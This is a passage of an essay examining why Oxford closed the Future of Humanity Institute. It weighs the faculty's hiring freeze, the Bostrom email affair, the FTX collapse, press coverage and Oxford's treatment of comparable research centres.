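Oxford and FHI use different language, but both accept that the faculty was struggling to administer an institute of FHI's size. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Sandberg attributes the unspent part of the 2018 gift partly to the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, and only then to the freezes. FHI's staff add that the faculty made the work harder than it needed to be.

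Every former staff member Ough interviewed for the article believed the freeze was designed to throttle FHI's work. In the book, he attributes this belief to FHI's staff without saying that all of them held it. Oxford has not publicly said what the freeze was for.

The fundraising freeze is the best evidence for the staff's view. A shortage of administrators would justify a pause in hiring researchers, but new donations might have paid for more administrators. However, FHI already had a large grant that it could not spend fast enough, so the faculty may have had good reason to avoid taking on more obligations to donors. The faculty also agreed to occasional exceptions to the hiring freeze, which suggests that at first it wanted to control FHI's growth rather than destroy the institute.

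That defence became weaker the longer the freeze lasted. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg writes that FHI's short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The faculty administered those contracts, so it must have foreseen the effect. A freeze of a few months could have been a pause for reorganisation, but by 2022 the faculty could see that the freeze was emptying the institute, and it kept the restrictions in place. Bostrom told Ough he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out". He may have been wrong about the faculty's intentions in 2020, but he was right about the effect.

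## Scandal, reputation and dislike of the ideas

Former staff blame paperwork, but much of the press coverage focused on FHI's rich admirers, its director's racist email, and the fraud committed by a billionaire who shared its priorities. Some critics also objected to FHI's ideas themselves. None of this can explain the freeze, which began before either scandal, but the decisions of 2023 and 2024 came after both.

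### The Guardian's two articles

In April 2024, the Guardian published a news report by Nick Robins-Early and, on the 28th, a longer article by Andrew Anthony. Robins-Early's report focused on a £1 million donation from the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk, and the headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough objects that the newspaper exploited a single donation to invoke "its favourite folk devil" and then retold the scandals of effective altruism.

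Ough objects to emphasis rather than error, and he has a point. Musk gave the money in 2015. Cherwell describes it as a £1 million donation to FHI, but according to the Oxford Times the institute received only part of a £1 million grant. This was probably some of the money that reached FHI that year through the Future of Life Institute, whose grants Musk financed. Even the full £1 million would have been less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy offered in 2018. Oxford accepted both gifts, and the freeze began five years after Musk's. His enthusiasm did become what Ough calls a "reputational hazard", but the clearest sign is the headline, which was published after the closure.

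Anthony (2024), in *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, reports that FHI became well known outside academia, particularly in Silicon Valley, where several billionaires praised it. He suggests that this cult-like following may have alienated Oxford's philosophers and administrators. His title quotes Émile Torres, who called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". Torres had supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, before becoming one of its fiercest critics.

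FHI's fame is easy to document, but its effect on the philosophers is a guess. One FHI alumnus, speaking to Ough, similarly wondered whether the institute had aroused jealousy in a profession where one person's gain in status is often another's loss. Neither guess fits the dates very well, because *Superintelligence* made Bostrom famous in 2014, and four years later the university was publicising the largest donation in the faculty's history.

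The faculty had decided to let FHI's last contracts lapse before the institute shut. Anthony also writes that it shut "without warning", which is how it looked from outside.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes human genetic enhancement, offered a different explanation. Its *End of the Future of Humanity* says it is not "much of a stretch" to think that Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace affected the university's attitude. This is speculation, and the Center presents it as such.

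### The 1996 email

Bostrom sent the email when he was a 23-year-old student in London. He sent it to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online community that hoped to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. Members were discussing offensive ways of speaking. As an example of the blunt style he liked, Bostrom gave the statement that black people were less intelligent than white people, and added that he thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the statement.

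Torres found the email in the list's archive. Bostrom heard that someone was looking for embarrassing material there, and on 9 January 2023 he published the email himself with an apology, *Apology for an Old Email*. He called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

Two other passages in the apology also drew criticism. Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to some disparities in cognitive capacity, but he declined to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, because it was not his area of expertise. He also rejected eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice about genetic screening, including for some enhancements. Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology together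 as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. An FHI alumnus who was not hostile to the institute told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

The university and the faculty reacted within days. According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a university spokesperson condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views that "this particular academic" had expressed, and said that both the university and the faculty were investigating. On 13 January the Faculty Board announced that it rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". The board was referring to views in the email "and their recent apology", so it seems to have objected to something in the apology too.

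The chair sent the board's statement to every philosophy student, and the faculty planned a meeting with students about racial equity. One black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. The faculty therefore had to respond to its own students as well as to newspapers. In the passages that Cherwell printed, however, the university and the board condemned Bostrom's views but did not mention his institute.

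The investigation ended with a finding dated 10 August 2023. The university told Bostrom that it did not regard him as a racist or think he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. It also noted that he had acknowledged the distress his actions caused. Bostrom has published only an extract of the finding, with a gap in the middle, so it is unclear whether the university also criticised him or set conditions for his return.

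The outcome makes it less likely that the email was a formal ground for closing FHI, because Oxford had just allowed the director back to work despite it. Oxford's reported denial to Bostrom is consistent with this.

But the affair had already hurt the institute. In March 2023 an anonymous writer argued in the forum post *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* that Bostrom should keep his professorship but let someone else run the institute. The writer reported that Jonas Sandbrink, the only full-time researcher left in the biosecurity group, had resigned, and quoted his complaint about Bostrom's "careless attitude". The Centre for Effective Altruism had condemned Bostrom's words, although a commenter pointed out that it later partly apologised for its statement. The acting director of a similar centre in Cambridge had publicly criticised Bostrom's apology.

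### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, though Ough misdates the collapse to October. Ough writes that every other person in Trajan House seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas that summer, while Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy there. FHI staff went too, though Toby Ord was apparently reluctant to get involved.

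The collapse deprived FHI of a possible rescuer, and Ough thinks it also tarnished everyone associated with Bankman-Fried. He writes in the book that "one can imagine the disgruntlement" among the philosophers, but this appears to be a guess, because he quotes no philosopher who was disgruntled.

Cherwell links FHI to Bankman-Fried through William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism who was Bankman-Fried's friend and had close ties to FHI. But MacAskill worked for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). If this friendship had been enough to close a research centre, GPI should have been in more danger than FHI, yet it stayed open 15 months longer.

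GPI also kept attracting money from effective altruists. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor, recommended two more grants to GPI, together worth almost £2.4 million, and planned to send part of the money through Oxford University. It evidently still thought it could fund research at Oxford after the scandal.

### What the dates allow

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public, so neither can have caused it. Oxford could in theory have learned of the email earlier, but nobody has claimed that it did. Both scandals also came too late to explain the departure of the AI governance team, Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation or the faculty's review in early 2022, and FHI had shrunk sharply before either of them.

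In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. This was about a year after FTX collapsed and less than five months after the university's finding on Bostrom. The scandals could have influenced the decision, but the order of events doesn't show that they did.

The commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had been consulted for a review of FHI's position doubted that the controversies won it any allies in Oxford, but said relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before them. Someone replying to the March 2023 post agreed that FHI "was dying before the apology". Another commenter there wrote that the university was making it hard to renew contracts as well as to hire. If so, the faculty's decision later that year extended an existing practice, though a comment from March cannot show whether the practice began before the scandal.

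Oxford has never stated the purpose of the freeze, but according to the anonymous March post, the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring until it "resolved administrative problems". The writer didn't explain how they knew. But the post appeared a year before FHI closed, before there was any dispute about why, and a conditional freeze would fit the faculty's occasional exceptions.

If the freeze was conditional, the email affair may have done most harm by making the freeze harder to lift. The university barred Bostrom from FHI business for about seven months. His staff could not get answers from the university without him, so serious negotiation about the institute's future must have been nearly impossible. At least one researcher resigned in the meantime, and the institute was smaller by the autumn.

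The row may also have made a change of director less likely. One commenter had heard from several people that Bostrom might otherwise have considered stepping down. Some of his supporters argued he should stay, at least for a while, so he would not appear to give in to bullying. Another admirer thought it would be better to close FHI than to hand it to someone else.

The August finding could have had a similar effect inside the faculty. Anyone there who thought Bostrom was a bad manager could no longer expect the investigation to remove him, but letting the contracts run out would end the problem without dismissing him. There is no evidence that anyone at Oxford reasoned like this. However, the affair could have contributed to the closure in this way even if Oxford was truthful when it told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with it.

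### How Oxford treated similar centres

Some testimony suggests that people at Oxford disliked the ideas. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university and the faculty had rarely shown pride in effective altruism and had "a weird beef" with it, apparently because of personal grudges. Ough adds that the movement's uncompromising utilitarianism can annoy people. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, saying that FHI had blurred the line between scientific inquiry and "activistic 'research'", and cited its proposal for a new British institute for biological security as an example.

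None of these people spoke for the faculty, and the first of them gave no examples of the grudges. Oxford's treatment of other centres is better evidence because it can be checked.

GPI is the closest comparison. Its researchers wrote about existential risk, the ethics of the long-term future, the dangers of AI and the moral status of digital minds. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves cite Bostrom's argument that any delay in building a vast and happy future wastes an astronomical amount of value. But GPI presented such ideas in a form that philosophers recognise. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists many articles in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. Some are by David Thorstad, who argued while at GPI that longtermists had overestimated the value of reducing existential risk.

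Ough noted that GPI had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. Commenters on *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* had already debated the comparison. One called GPI an "existence proof" that a university could house this kind of work. Another replied that FHI's research was more "out there" and might have made cooperation impossible under any director, though this commenter doubted it.

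The first commenter, citing inside information, replied that FHI's trouble with Oxford had "very little to do" with its research agenda. The commenter also pointed out that the university had supported FHI for years when its agenda was similar. The second point is stronger because it doesn't rely on an anonymous source, and Oxford's acceptance of the 2018 gift supports it.

GPI then closed at the end of July 2025, soon after Ough finished his book. It gave no reason in its closing history, and neither GPI nor Oxford seems to have published one elsewhere. GPI may have run short of money or senior staff (MacAskill was by then also working at Forethought), or the faculty may have lost patience with it too, though GPI did not complain about the faculty as FHI had. Until someone explains the closure, it is hardly evidence of hostility to longtermism, but it makes Ough's example of a survivor much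 less persuasive.

The charge of eugenics applies most naturally to FHI's early work on human enhancement. Julian Savulescu, who directed Oxford's Uehiro Centre for most of its existence, worked on the same subject and edited a book about it with Bostrom. Oxford nevertheless kept the Uehiro Centre, as the endowed, independent institute that Ursula Coope announced in 2024. Oxford evidently did not regard research on enhancement as a reason to close a centre, at least when the centre had a secure income and covered many other questions in practical ethics.

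The Human-Centered AI Lab is a weaker comparison than Ough makes it seem. Ough places it within four months of the closure, but Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) is dated 6 September, nearly five months after. The university may have announced the lab a little earlier.

The official descriptions also give the lab a narrower purpose than FHI's, which counts against Ough's inference that the lab was a replacement. In *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, Oxford's Humanities Division says philosophers and technologists will turn concepts such as reason, decentralisation and human autonomy into open-source software. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, in its own *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, compares this "pipeline from philosophy to code" to the traditional one from philosophy to law. Neither announcement mentions FHI or existential risk.

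The lab also fitted into the faculty more easily than FHI had. Its director, Philipp Koralus, was already a member, and the lab's funder endowed a professorship for him. Oxford put the lab inside the existing Institute for Ethics in AI, which could presumably do some of the administration. The lab is therefore only modest evidence that the faculty's own office had time to spare when Oxford said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" for FHI.

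The funding is better evidence about Oxford's attitude to technology money. It came from the Cosmos Institute, a new non-profit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, whose founding fellows included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. On Anthony's theory, the technology industry's admiration for Bostrom had helped to alienate his colleagues, yet within months of closing FHI, Oxford was publicly welcoming support from the same industry.
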